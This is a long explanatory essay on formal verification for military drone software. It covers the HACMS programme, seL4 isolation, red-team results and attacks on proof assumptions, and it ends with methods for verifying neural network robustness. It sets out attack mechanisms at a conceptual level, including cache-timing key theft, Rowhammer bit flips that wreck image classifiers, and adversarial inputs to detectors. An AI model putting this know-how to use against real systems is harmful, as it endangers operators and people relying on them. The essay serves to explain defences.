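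The first guarantee satisfies the second component's assumption, and the first two guarantees together satisfy the third's. The requirement then follows from the contracts alone. Three components with 1,000 possible states each have up to a billion combined states, but engineers who check them separately have only 3,000 to consider. If the contracts do not imply the requirement, AGREE returns a counterexample.

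Engineers must still show that each component satisfies its contract. The method lets them do this by testing or proof, so the conclusion for the whole aircraft is only as strong as the weakest evidence for any component. Rockwell Collins also modelled only five components when it checked these requirements, and relied on the rest of the design to rule out other paths to the flight computer.

The company Galois developed a programming language called Ivory for writing the components themselves. Many break-ins exploit C programs that write past the end of an array and overwrite other data in memory. In Ivory, arrays have fixed lengths, programmers cannot do arithmetic on memory addresses, and a pointer always refers to something. The compiler turns Ivory programs into C that keeps these properties, and adds checks for errors such as numbers that grow too large. The team rewrote all the quadcopter's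 flight-control functions and critical parts of the helicopter's software in Ivory. Memory safety is a much weaker property than correctness, though, since a memory-safe program can still calculate the wrong heading.

On the mission computer, seL4 enforced the boundaries between software components. The quadcopter's camera software and Wi-Fi link ran on an ordinary copy of Linux inside a virtual machine, a compartment that imitates a complete computer. A separate cryptography component held the keys and was the only component connected to the software that passes messages to the flight computer. If the cryptography component works correctly, no unauthenticated command can reach the flight computer from anywhere else on the mission computer, including Linux.

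A correct design is of little use if the kernel is not configured to match it. A system of this size has tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities, too many to set up reliably by hand. A tool called Trusted Build therefore generated the configuration, and the code that connects the components, directly from the AADL model.

*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes the helicopter's conversion as a series of steps. Boeing's engineers first moved the existing mission software, unchanged, into a virtual machine on seL4. This added no security by itself, but it let them split the software into several compartments and then replace the critical ones with new code. They did most of this work themselves. This may be the most useful result of HACMS for an armed force with many existing aircraft, because Boeing did not have to start again or hire a team of logicians.

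### Verified parsers

Contracts and compartments still leave the parsers exposed. Fisher and colleagues describe an attack on a car by the researchers Tadayoshi Kohno and Stefan Savage, who built a song file that played normally on a computer. The parser in the car's CD player accepted the file, but extra data in it overran a buffer and let the researchers run their own code.

The HACMS researchers proved that the quadcopter's software discards any malformed or unauthenticated message and that it eventually acts on every valid message it receives. The second proof matters because software that discarded every message would still meet the first requirement.

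Complicated file formats are harder, partly because nobody may have written down exactly what a valid file is. To build the SafeDocs tools, DARPA's researchers examined how existing software reads such files and recorded the rules in machine-readable form. They removed ambiguities, simplified the format until automatic tools could verify it, and generated scanners that check whether a file is valid before any other program opens it. Such a scanner would have stopped the song, but it cannot stop a valid message that contains a harmful order or a valid photograph of a decoy tank.

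### What the red team tried

After each of the programme's three phases, the red team attacked the new versions. It had the design documents, models, analysis results, source code and binaries. Fisher reports in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that the team also attended design meetings. Few real attackers would know as much, so secrecy cannot explain the team's failure.

In the first round, the attackers spent six weeks trying to break into the quadcopter by radio and failed. In the second, the researchers gave them full administrator rights on the Linux system next to the verified software, as if an attack on the camera had already succeeded, so they could run any code they liked there. During a flight they wrecked the camera application, but they could not get out of the Linux system's compartment or disturb the flight. They also failed to escape from the equivalent compartment on the Little Bird.

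The final helicopter demonstration took place in Arizona in February 2017, with a safety pilot on board. In one attack, a compromised maintenance device plugged into a USB socket released a virus into the data-logging software, and the virus tried to spread from there and disable the camera. In the other, camera software containing hidden malicious code tried to reroute the helicopter into forbidden airspace. Both attacks failed. Because they were staged, they are weaker evidence than the six-week assessments, but they covered two routes of attack that matter to armed forces, a disloyal mechanic and a corrupted supplier.

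Cofer and colleagues report that the red team found no exploitable vulnerability in the rebuilt parts of either aircraft. It found no memory corruption, arithmetic faults or isolation failures in the final verified components. The red team concluded in its final report that the vehicles resisted most forms of attack "to a degree rarely seen even in hardened, fielded systems".

In August 2021 DARPA let visitors to the DEF CON hacking conference in Las Vegas attack a quadcopter running the HACMS software. The organisers had prevented it from flying for safety reasons. According to Air Force Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo*, nobody took it over. Visitors could break into the camera software or crash its virtual machine, but the ground station kept control and could restart the camera. A video at the event showed hackers using a camera flaw in a conventional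 quadcopter to overwrite the encryption keys and fly the aircraft to their own base. The contest adds only a little to the earlier results, because visitors had less time than the red team and anyone who knew how to break seL4 would have had good reasons to keep it secret.

These results are strong evidence that the isolation worked, but weaker evidence of how much the proofs contributed, because the researchers changed several things at once. The rebuilt quadcopter encrypted and authenticated its commands, which the original had sent unencrypted. The engineers also divided the helicopter's mission software, which had originally run as a single large program. They could have made both changes without proving anything, and HACMS had no aircraft with the new design and an unverified kernel for comparison. A small kernel and a good design probably account for much of the improvement. The best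 evidence that the proofs also helped is indirect. Heiser notes that researchers have found critical vulnerabilities in QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx, commercial systems that also use small kernels but lack comparable proofs.

### "Virtually all exploitable vulnerabilities"

The people who built the aircraft made more cautious claims about formal methods than DARPA does. DARPA says these techniques "eliminate virtually all exploitable vulnerabilities", and that if software is proven to do what it should and nothing else, nobody can hack it.

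Cofer and colleagues assume that an authorised user may order anything, including a crash, because it would be a mistake to limit in advance what a legitimate user may do with a military drone. They see no straightforward remedy if an attacker takes over an authorised user's identity. They also assume that an enemy can always jam the radio or flood it with messages. Developers can require the software to reject unauthorised commands and to follow a set procedure when the link fails, but nobody can prove that the operator's orders will arrive. Fisher and colleagues add that HACMS excluded attackers with physical access and assumed correct hardware. They chose this threat model because a remote attack can hit many vehicles at once, whereas a physical attack takes more effort per vehicle. This was reasonable for a research programme, but it means the threat model does not cover attacks on a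 captured drone.

Some of the software stayed unverified too. The Little Bird's flight computer ran VxWorks, a commercial operating system without such proofs, because of the helicopter's hardware. The team accepted this because the mission computer stood between the flight computer and the outside world. Most of the Trusted Build tool was also unverified, although the team verified the code it used for communication between components on seL4.

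In its case study *HACMS*, DARPA writes that the hackers were "mathematically guaranteed" to remain in the camera's compartment. At least for the quadcopter, the proofs did not establish this. To host Linux, its mission computer needed the version of seL4 that supports virtual machines on 32-bit Arm. The developers had proved functional correctness for that version, but not the integrity and confidentiality theorems. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* also acknowledges that the step from the kernel's theorems to the security of the whole aircraft was informal. The red team's results suggest that the informal parts were sound, but those results are evidence from testing, which DARPA wanted to replace.

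DARPA's phrase is most defensible for coding errors in the verified parts, where the red team found nothing to exploit. It does not apply to design flaws. If the specification had left out authentication, the verified code would have lacked it too, as PX4 did.

### What isolation does for a detector

The quadcopter's camera software did a simple version of a task that armed forces now use neural networks for. It took in video, found objects of a chosen colour, drew boxes round them and sent the pictures to the ground station. The researchers treated the software as untrusted from the start, and the red team's administrator rights let it make the software misbehave in any way an attacker could program. The isolation argument would not change if a neural network replaced the colour detector, because the kernel enforces the same policy whether the program inside the compartment is simple, learned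 or malicious.

Suppose the reconnaissance drone's policy lets the detector send messages to the mission manager but gives it no route to the flight controls or the keys. An attacker who takes complete control of the detector, for example through a malicious image file, still cannot send the flight computer a command, read the keys or change another program's memory. This guarantee covers every attack on the detector, including attacks nobody has thought of, provided that the kernel's assumptions hold and the mission manager handles the messages safely. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* includes the assumption that devices able to write directly to memory do not misbehave. This assumption needs particular care here because neural networks often run on graphics processors, which can write to memory directly.

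A recent test with real autonomy software shows that the benefit depends on where engineers draw the boundaries. Collins Aerospace, the successor to Rockwell Collins, makes RapidEdge, which coordinates several drones. The operator sets a goal and some preferences, and the software on each aircraft plans the team's actions and sends its autopilot an airspeed, bank angle and rate of climb. In *Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System*, Cofer (2025) reports that Collins ran RapidEdge without modification in a Linux virtual machine on seL4. RapidEdge completed a surveillance mission with several drones and behaved as it had in an earlier flight demonstration.

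This time the test took place on the ground. RapidEdge needs several processor cores, and seL4's support for them was unfinished, so Collins ran one virtual machine on one core of a development board. Other computers simulated the aircraft, the sensors and two RapidEdge applications that did not fit. The test showed that existing autonomy software can run on a verified kernel without changes, which is valuable to a force that cannot afford to rewrite its software.

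It did not give RapidEdge the protection that the HACMS camera had. The code for reading the sensors, planning the mission and commanding the autopilot all sat in the same virtual machine. An attacker who broke in through the sensor code could therefore use the autopilot connection, because the policy allowed that machine to steer the aircraft. seL4 would keep the attacker away from software in other compartments, but they could still order a dive. Collins had completed the equivalent of the first step in the Little Bird's conversion. Cofer points out that the machine exposed only one interface, which reduces the ways in. The company plans to add firewalls on the machine's connections, a network guard and a monitor of its behaviour. In the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), John Hatcliff of Kansas State University describes work to apply contracts to RapidEdge and other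 systems, with some of the checks running during operation.

Even with better compartments, the detector's reports could be false. The mission manager can check that a report has the right format, that its label is on the permitted list, that the confidence score lies between 0 and 1, and that the box fits inside the image. A report that labels a tank as a lorry passes all these checks. An attacker who controls the detector can send such reports indefinitely, and one with an adversarial patch can produce them without breaking into anything, even though all the software works as its proofs require.

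Even Anjana Rajan, who wants mathematical proof behind every defence system, told the 2026 seL4 summit that "local correctness does not translate to system reliability". The whole system can be unpredictable even when each component behaves as proven.

The harm a false report does depends on how the drone uses it. If the drone only sends pictures and labels to an operator, the operator may notice the mistake. A munition that steers itself towards whatever the detector selects is harder to protect, because the mission manager has to turn the detector's reports into changes of course. An attacker who controls those reports can choose where the weapon goes without sending commands to the flight computer directly.

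## Attacks on what a software proof takes for granted

An attacker who cannot break verified code can attack the assumptions behind its proof. A proof may assume that unverified programs around the code behave well, that the processor leaks no information, that memory keeps what the program stored, and that the enemy does not have physical possession of the machine, but any of these assumptions can fail.

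### A verified library that still crashed

Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a library that compresses and decompresses files in the widely used zlib format, and proved it correct in Lean. Lean is a programming language as well as a theorem prover, so its users can prove theorems about the same code that they later compile and run. One of the main theorems covers all data smaller than one gigabyte:

decompress(compress(data)) = data

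Compression therefore never loses or changes anything. But the equation covers only files that the library's own compressor produced, and an attacker can send any file.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break the library in April 2026. The tester deleted the theorems and documentation to hide that the code was verified, then gave the rest to an agent running Anthropic's Claude. The agent mainly used fuzzing, or running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs and watching for crashes. In about 19 hours, 16 fuzzers ran the library 105,823,818 times. The agent also wrote 48 files that imitated known flaws in older zlib software, so this test was closer to a deliberate attack than CSmith's tests with random programs.

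The testing found no memory error in the verified code, but it did find one in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every Lean program relies on for jobs such as reserving memory. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24, because each block needs a 24-byte header. If a program asks for 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the largest number a 64-bit counter can hold, the sum is 2⁶⁴ + 23, which is too large for the counter and wraps round to 23. The runtime then reserves only 23 bytes but lets the program write far more than that. Every version of Lean 4 up to that time had this flaw, and a fix was pending when the tester published the result.

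The second flaw was in lean-zip's archive parser. The parser read the size of a compressed file from the archive's header and tried to reserve that much memory without checking the file's actual size. A 156-byte archive whose header gave a size of several exabytes crashed the program. The ordinary unzip tool makes this check, which would also have kept a malicious archive from reaching the flaw in the runtime.

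Nobody had proved anything about the archive parser. The tester had at first described all the code under test as verified, which shows that even a specialist can misjudge which code a proof covers. An army that buys a "verified" component is likely to make the same mistake.

Tests of the verified compiler CompCert with Csmith had shown a similar pattern fifteen years earlier. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) reported six bugs in CompCert's unverified front end that made the compiler produce wrong programs without warning. One affected a function that checks whether −1 is at most a value that can only be 0 or 1. The function should always return yes, but the compiled version returned no.

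CSmith also exposed an error in the description of the PowerPC processor that CompCert's proof used. One instruction has a 16-bit field for a signed number, whose minimum is −32,768, but CompCert produced instructions containing −44,432. The proof permitted this because the description set no limit on the field. The assembler, a separate tool that turns instructions into machine code, rejected the number, so no faulty program resulted. This kind of error is harder to guard against than an unverified parser, because the proof was complete and the mistake was in the description of the processor.

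### Secrets that leak through timing

seL4's confidentiality theorem does not cover how long operations take. Processors keep recently used data in caches, small memories that are much faster than main memory, and programs that take turns on a processor share them.

Suppose the drone's cryptography component shares a processor with a detector that an attacker has taken over. The detector fills the cache with its own data and waits for its next turn. The cryptography component then looks up a table entry whose position depends on the radio key, which pushes some of the detector's data out of the cache. When the detector reads its data again, the part that was pushed out takes longer to read, which reveals roughly which table entry the cryptography component used. After many repetitions, the attacker may be able to work out the key. The detector reads only its own memory throughout, so it never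 makes a request that the kernel would refuse.

Speculative execution makes the problem worse. To save time, a processor predicts which instructions will come next and runs them before checking the prediction. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the data it loaded may stay in the cache. In a Spectre attack, the attacker triggers a wrong prediction that loads secret data, then uses timing to find the traces. Even a correct program can leak data this way. *Time Protection*, a project page from Trustworthy Systems, the Sydney research group that develops seL4, calls timing channels the last fundamentally unsolved security problem in operating systems.

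The group's remedy, time protection, gives each compartment its own part of the large caches. The kernel cannot divide the small ones, so it wipes them whenever it switches between compartments. The time a wipe takes may depend on what the last program did, which would be another leak, so the kernel must make every switch last as long as the slowest one. If a switch can take from 20 to 50 microseconds, for example, the kernel always waits until 50 have passed.

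Most processors give the kernel no way to do this. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) describes earlier tests on x86 and Arm, the two main processor families. The chips lacked instructions for wiping many of their internal stores, and the kernel could not always switch off the corresponding features, so it could not close some timing channels. Researchers at ETH Zurich have since designed an instruction called fence.t for RISC-V, an open processor standard. It wipes all the state inside a processor core and then waits until a fixed time. A RISC-V working group is considering adding it to the standard, but a drone builder who needs an Arm-based Nvidia computer cannot use it.

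The proof for seL4 is unfinished too. *Formalising the Prevention of Microarchitectural Timing Channels by OSes* (Sison et al., 2023) defines time protection mathematically and proves it for a generic model of an operating system. Work on seL4 itself stopped when funding ran out and restarted in 2025 with money from Germany's Cyberagentur, a government agency for cybersecurity research.

The researchers first planned to add a running record of every memory address the kernel touches to seL4's specification, since touching memory changes the cache. This broke many existing proofs that relied on certain operations changing nothing, because those operations now changed the record. Sison (2026), in *Where are we with Time Protection*, counted more than 685 breakages, even after the team had repaired some. The new method is to set the permitted addresses in advance and prove that the kernel's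 references never point outside them. As of September 2026, the team was still proving this for the abstract specification and had not yet carried the result down to the C code or verified one-way communication between compartments.

Armed forces use one-way communication to pass data from a less secret system to a more secret one without letting anything back. If the two systems share memory, the receiver can still signal to the sender, because its reads can push data out of the cache and the sender can measure the delay. Copying the data into separate memory closes this channel, but in tests on seL4 it added about 19 to 34% overhead per page of memory.

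Timing attacks are probably a modest risk for the small reconnaissance drone. The attacker must already be running code in one compartment and still needs a way to send the stolen key out. The designers can also put the keys on a separate chip that shares no cache with the detector. A headquarters server that handles data at several levels of secrecy on one processor is much more exposed.

### Bits that change in memory

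Proofs about software normally assume that a stored number stays the same until the program changes it. Computer memory stores each bit as a small electrical charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses some rows so rapidly that charge leaks from cells in a neighbouring row and a bit there flips. The program never writes to the neighbouring row, so software rules about which programs may write to which parts of memory do not prevent the attack.

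In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) carried out the first such attack on the memory of a separate graphics processor, the type of chip that runs most neural networks. They flipped eight bits on an Nvidia A6000 workstation card and used the flips to damage image classifiers belonging to another user of the card.

One flip was enough because of the way computers store a network's weights, the numbers it learned in training. A common 16-bit format has one bit for the sign, five for the exponent, which sets the number's scale, and ten for the fraction. A flip in the highest exponent bit changes a weight of 0.5 as follows:

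| | Sign | Exponent | Fraction | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0 | 01110 | 0000000000 | 0.5 |
| After | 0 | 11110 | 0000000000 | 32,768 |

The weight becomes 65,536 times larger and can dominate everything the network calculates from it. Lin and colleagues reduced one model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%, the same as random guessing among the test's 1,000 categories. Accuracy fell below 1% in all five models they attacked.

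A digital signature on a model file also doesn't catch this kind of damage. It shows that the file was intact when the computer loaded it, but the flip happens later, in the copy in memory. Likewise, a proof about a network applies only to the weights that the verifier examined.

Nvidia confirmed the finding and recommended error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits so that the hardware can detect and repair errors. On the A6000, ECC reduces speed by up to 10% and usable memory by 6.25%. The 2025 attack relied on ECC being off, and every flip it produced was a single-bit error that ECC could have repaired.

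That advice was sufficient for about a year. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) produced up to 500 times as many flips as the best earlier attack on a graphics card. The ECC on these cards can repair one wrong bit in a 16-byte block and detect two, but three can pass as valid data. With ECC on, the researchers could still crash an A6000 about once an hour on average, and they also gained full control of the computer. Nvidia now recommends hardware isolation as well as ECC, according to a summary by OSG (2026), which runs a shared computing pool for scientists. The isolation limits which parts of the main memory a graphics processor can reach.

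These attacks require the attacker to run programs on the graphics processor. That is a realistic danger on a shared server, but on a drone the attacker would first have to break into the software. The results also vary between chips. The 2025 tests produced no bit flips on an Nvidia RTX 3080 or on an A100, which uses a different type of memory. Neither these results nor the flips on the A6000 show whether a drone's computer is vulnerable.

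### A machine in enemy hands

Someone who captures a drone can open it, connect instruments to its circuits and take as long as they like. DornerWorks, which builds systems on the seL4 kernel, has adapted the kernel to the Throwbot 3, a small reconnaissance robot that soldiers and police throw into buildings. In its talk in the seL4 Foundation's 2026 programme, the company warned that such light robots are easy to commandeer, carry off and take apart. A verified kernel can stop a hijacked camera program from reading the robot's secrets, but it cannot stop someone who removes the storage chip and reads it on another computer.

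Encryption is the usual protection for stored data. If the drone encrypts its model, software and mission records, an attacker who takes the storage chip cannot read them without the key. The designers must then decide where to keep the key, because encryption adds almost no protection if the key is in an ordinary file, as PX4's signing key is.

A secure element is a small chip that holds keys and uses them internally, so the main computer can send it a message and get back a tag without the key ever leaving the chip. Some secure hardware also erases its keys when sensors detect an opened case or an abnormal voltage. This kind of tamper resistance makes an attack more expensive and means the attacker needs more skill. Its effectiveness has to be tested in a laboratory, because the attacker may use probes, lasers or measurements of power consumption that no software model includes.

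Even a perfect secure element has a weakness on a drone. The drone has to start and run without anyone typing a password, so it carries everything needed to unlock the model. If it lands undamaged and still has power, its captors may be able to make the chip sign commands, or feed images to the working detector and study its outputs, without extracting the key.

Operators can limit this by loading a fresh key before each flight and keeping it only in memory that loses its contents without power. The key is then lost if the drone crashes and loses power, although the contents of some memory chips fade slowly enough for a quick and well-equipped captor to recover them. The ground station should also stop accepting a missing drone's key. These measures don't protect a model that the enemy has already copied.

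Engineers can still prove that the software never sends a key through a maintenance port, that it erases the key when a sensor reports tampering, and that the ground station rejects keys its operators have cancelled. Each of these proofs assumes that the hardware works correctly.

### Moving the boundary outward

Supporters of proof can reply that most of these failures occurred outside limits the developers had already stated. Lean's runtime was part of lean-zip's trusted computing base, and lean-zip's archive parser had no theorems. seL4's developers publish the assumptions behind their proofs, which do not cover timing. On this view the failures support proof, because testers who searched the verified code for memory errors and wrong translations found none, and defenders knew where else to look.

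Developers can also extend a proof to cover an assumption that has failed. After the CSmith reports, CompCert's main developer verified some of the number-conversion rules that had caused trouble in the front end. seL4's developers verified the binary, which removed the compiler from their trusted computing base.

Device drivers, the programs that operate hardware such as radios and network cards, are the next target. The company Galois has verified an existing network driver written in C, together with a model of the device that engineers derived from its datasheet. But datasheets are often wrong or incomplete, as Liam Murphy of UNSW Sydney points out in the seL4 Foundation's programme, so Murphy's team derives its specifications from the chip's design files and checks the design for faults in the process. The German company PlanV is to verify the hardware that carries out fence.t.

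Each extension can expose another gap. Sison notes that programmers write software for seL4 according to its reference manual, but nobody has fully proved that the kernel's formal specification matches the manual. Researchers have verified the main message loop of a library that runs on seL4, assuming that the specification and the manual match. The proofs that they match are nearly complete for a few operations.

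The reply is strongest for software. Lean's developers can repair one function and protect every Lean program rebuilt with the fix, and a team can realistically review a runtime and a few parsers more carefully than it could review millions of lines of code. Martin Dehnel-Wild of Kry10, a company that sells an operating system based on seL4, told the 2026 summit that the aim is to make attacks so expensive that adversaries turn elsewhere. A short list of assumptions helps with that even if some of them don't fully hold.

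The reply is much weaker for hardware, because one item on the short list, "the processor and memory work correctly", covers billions of components in designs that manufacturers mostly keep secret. Murphy's method needs the design files, which his team has because its chip is open source. A drone maker that buys Nvidia computers normally does not have them. Rowhammer also depends on the physical behaviour of individual memory chips, so even a correct design file would not show whether a particular chip is vulnerable.

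Assumptions can also become false after the proof is finished. In July 2025, it looked reasonable to assume that ECC on the A6000 repairs the bit flips that attackers can cause. By August 2026 that assumption was wrong, although the card had not changed. An armed force that relies on a proof therefore needs someone to keep checking the proof's assumptions for as long as the equipment is in service.

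Physical capture is the hardest case for this reply. Researchers can honestly state in advance that a proof holds only if the enemy does not have the hardware, but an army that sends cheap drones over enemy lines knows it will lose some of them, and the enemy may recover those.

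## Proving that a neural network resists small changes to its input

Anyone who recovers a drone with a working detector can experiment on its neural network to look for slight changes to an image that alter what it detects. A neural network verifier is a program that searches for the same changes and tries to prove that none exist. It analyzes the trained network itself, which proofs about kernels and message handlers don't cover.

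### Robustness as a formula

A classifier computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, define robustness through the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. While the margin is positive, the answer is right. The network is robust at an image x, within a limit ε, if

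margin(x′) > 0 for every image x′ that differs from x by at most ε in each pixel value.

Pixel values usually run from 0 to 1 in these calculations, so ε = 2/255 lets each value rise or fall by up to two of the 256 brightness levels.

A robustness proof covers one image and small changes to it. A proof for a photograph of a lorry does not cover the next frame of the same video, so researchers attempt the proof on thousands of test images and report certified accuracy, the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier has proved robustness. A certified accuracy of 60% is an average over the test set and does not guarantee that the network will be correct or robust on any new image from a drone's camera.

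A drone could also run a verifier in flight, without the clean image, if the verifier were fast enough. If an attacker has changed an image by at most ε, the clean image lies within ε of the altered one. A proof that the network gives the same label to every image within ε of the altered one therefore shows that it would have given the clean image that label too.

### A network small enough to check by hand

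The following network has two inputs, two hidden units and one output, which stands for the margin:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

y = h₂ − 2h₁

ReLU, the most common building block of such networks, returns its input if the input is positive (the unit is active) and zero otherwise (the unit is inactive). At the point (1.0, 0.5), h₁ is 0.5, h₂ is 1.5 and y is 0.5. The task is to prove that y stays positive when each input changes by up to ε = 0.1.

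Interval bound propagation, the method that needs the least computation, calculates a range for each value in the network, one layer at a time. Since x₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and x₂ between 0.4 and 0.6, h₁ lies between 0.3 and 0.7 and h₂ between 1.3 and 1.7. The lower bound for y combines the lowest h₂ with the highest h₁, which gives 1.3 − 2 × 0.7 = −0.1, and the upper bound is 1.7 − 2 × 0.3 = 1.1. This range includes negative numbers, so the method hasn't ruled out a negative y. But no input actually produces −0.1, because h₂ is at its lowest only when x₁ is 0.9, and h₁ is at its highest only when x₁ is 1.1.

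Exact reasoning keeps track of this connection. Both units stay active throughout the region, so each ReLU simply passes on its input, and

y = (x₁ + x₂) − 2(x₁ − x₂) = 3x₂ − x₁.

The lowest value is 3 × 0.4 − 1.1 = 0.1 and the highest is 3 × 0.6 − 0.9 = 0.9, so the network is robust at this point.

With ε = 0.15, the same formula gives a lowest value of 3 × 0.35 − 1.15 = −0.1, and an actual input, (1.15, 0.35), produces it. Running the network once on this input confirms the counterexample. In general, the lowest value is 0.5 − 4ε, which reaches zero at ε = 0.125, the exact limit of robustness at this point.

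Interval bound propagation is an incomplete method. If it succeeds, the network is robust, but if it fails, the network may still be robust. A complete method always reaches the right answer, given enough time. The difference affects published figures. In *Cascading Robustness Verification*, Maleki and Adibi (2026) tested a network that reads handwritten digits, and one incomplete verifier certified 22% of the test images. When they ran a quicker, looser verifier first, the two together certified 36%, partly because the tighter one had failed to finish on some images. The true figure could have been as high as 48%. The network was the same throughout, so a buyer who compares two detectors by their certified accuracy is partly comparing the verifiers.

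### Splitting the problem into cases

Most current verifiers use better bounds than intervals. They carry linear formulas in the inputs from layer to layer, and where they cannot tell whether a ReLU is active, they enclose it between straight lines. Suppose the little network receives the point (0.3, 0.7), where y is 1.0, and ε is 0.4. The sum x₁ + x₂ is still always positive, so h₂ is active. But x₁ − x₂ can be anything from −1.2 to 0.4, so h₁ is unstable, which means that it is active for some inputs in the region and inactive for others. A straight line through the two ends of that range lies above the ReLU everywhere between them:

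h₁ ≤ 0.25(x₁ − x₂) + 0.3

With this line in place of h₁, y is at least 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.6, which is −0.2 at its lowest. This is a clear improvement on the −0.6 that intervals would have given, but because the bound is still negative, it doesn't prove that the network resists small changes to its input.

Branch-and-bound splits the problem on the unstable unit. If x₁ is at least x₂, the unit is active and y = 3x₂ − x₁, which is never below 3 × 0.3 − 0.7 = 0.2. If x₁ is smaller than x₂, the unit is inactive and y = x₁ + x₂, which is never below −0.1 + 0.3 = 0.2. The two cases cover every input, and y is positive in both, so the network is robust here too.

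On a larger network the verifier repeats this many times. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure. The verifier starts with a queue that contains only the whole problem. It takes one problem at a time from the queue and computes a lower bound on the margin. If the bound is positive, that problem is finished. If not, the verifier picks an undecided unit and adds two subproblems to the queue, one with the unit active and one with it inactive. The property holds if the queue becomes empty. It fails if the verifier has fixed every unit in some subproblem and the bound is still negative.

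Ren and colleagues report search trees of between 163 and 2,535 subproblems for five small image classifiers. They also noticed that the bound almost always rises with each split, so a verifier can fix several units at once and skip the intermediate steps. Doing so cut the average time by 17 to 30%.

### Why no method is fast on every network

Each split can double the number of cases. A network with 300 unstable units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive units, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. In practice, good bounds rule out nearly all of them, but no known method does so for every network, because deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly, and a fast general method for finding one would also give fast methods for many other hard problems.

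Logic puzzles show why it is hard to build a verifier that is fast on every network. Suppose a, b and c can each be 0 (false) or 1 (true), and a puzzle requires "a or b or not c". The unit ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 if the requirement fails and 0 if it holds. A network with one such unit for each requirement, and a few more to reject values between 0 and 1, can encode a puzzle with hundreds of requirements. The network can then produce a particular output only if the puzzle has a solution, so a verifier that was fast on every network could quickly determine whether any such puzzle has a solution.

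*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports on the field's annual contest, which includes 100 problems of this type with up to 100 variables. Four tools solved them all, so problems in practice are often far easier than the theoretical worst case. But difficulty also depends on how the network is written. Another 120 contest problems use networks that a program rewrote to contain more unstable units while computing exactly the same function. The tool in third place overall could settle only 94 of them.

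### The collision-avoidance networks

Work on ACAS Xu, a prototype system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, established the field. In 2017 Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and three colleagues published Reluplex, a complete verifier, and tested it on the prototype's networks. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear inequalities, with rules for ReLU units. It splits a unit into two cases only when those rules cannot resolve it.

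Ladner and colleagues describe 45 networks, each with 300 units in six layers. Each network receives five numbers about the positions and movements of the aircraft and produces five scores, one for each possible piece of advice. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. The requirements cover whole sets of situations, such as all those in which another aircraft is close ahead, so one proof holds for every encounter in the set. This is a far more useful guarantee than robustness around a single image.

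The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The contest now tests four of the requirements on all 45 networks and six more on one network each. This makes 186 questions, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. In 2026, three tools answered every question, finding that the requirement held in 139 cases and failed in 47.

A failure gives the engineers an exact situation in which the network's advice breaks a rule they wrote, but it does not show that two aircraft would have collided. The engineers can then retrain the network, override it in that situation, or decide that the rule was too strict.

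### Certificates from random noise

Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network's units at all. The method adds random noise to the image, with standard deviation σ in each pixel value, and runs the network on many noisy copies. The class that wins most often becomes the answer. Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning class, and pB the probability for the runner-up. The winner stays the same for every image within a distance

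R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

of the original. Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve, and Φ⁻¹ turns a probability back into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28.

If the attacker shifts the image by a distance d, the noisy copies all shift by d/σ standard deviations. In the worst case, this lowers the winner's probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ) and raises the runner-up's to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + d/σ). Setting these two probabilities equal and solving for d gives the formula for R.

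With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, R is about 0.64. The distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so if a change is spread evenly, the same R allows a smaller change to each value in a larger image. A 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 values, and an attacker who spreads a change of 0.64 evenly can alter each by about three brightness levels. On a 1,000 by 1,000 colour image, the attacker can alter each value by less than a tenth of a level.

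The certificate is statistical because nobody knows pA exactly. If the network gives all of 1,000 noisy copies the same class, then with 99.9% confidence pA is at least 0.001^(1/1000), or about 0.993, and pB is at most 0.007. For σ = 0.5, this gives R = 1.23, with up to a 0.1% chance that the estimate of pA is too high and the certificate unjustified. Even if 100,000 copies all received the same class, the radius would be only 1.91. The guarantee applies to the vote among noisy copies, not to the original network, so a drone would have to run its detector many times on each frame.

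Sampling can also provide a much weaker guarantee. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) presents a verifier whose exact analysis can grow exponentially with the number of unstable units. For networks that exact analysis cannot handle, the verifier can instead sample inputs from the region and predict a range that contains the outputs with a stated probability. This is reasonable protection against sensor noise, which is random, but poor protection against an adversary, who picks the rare input for which the prediction fails. Randomised smoothing does cover the worst input within its radius, and chance affects only its estimate of pA.

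### How far the tools reach

The main track of the 2026 contest had 3,373 questions. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, or 94%. It combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound on a graphics processor. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, so the skill needed to write a competitive verifier may no longer be much of an obstacle.

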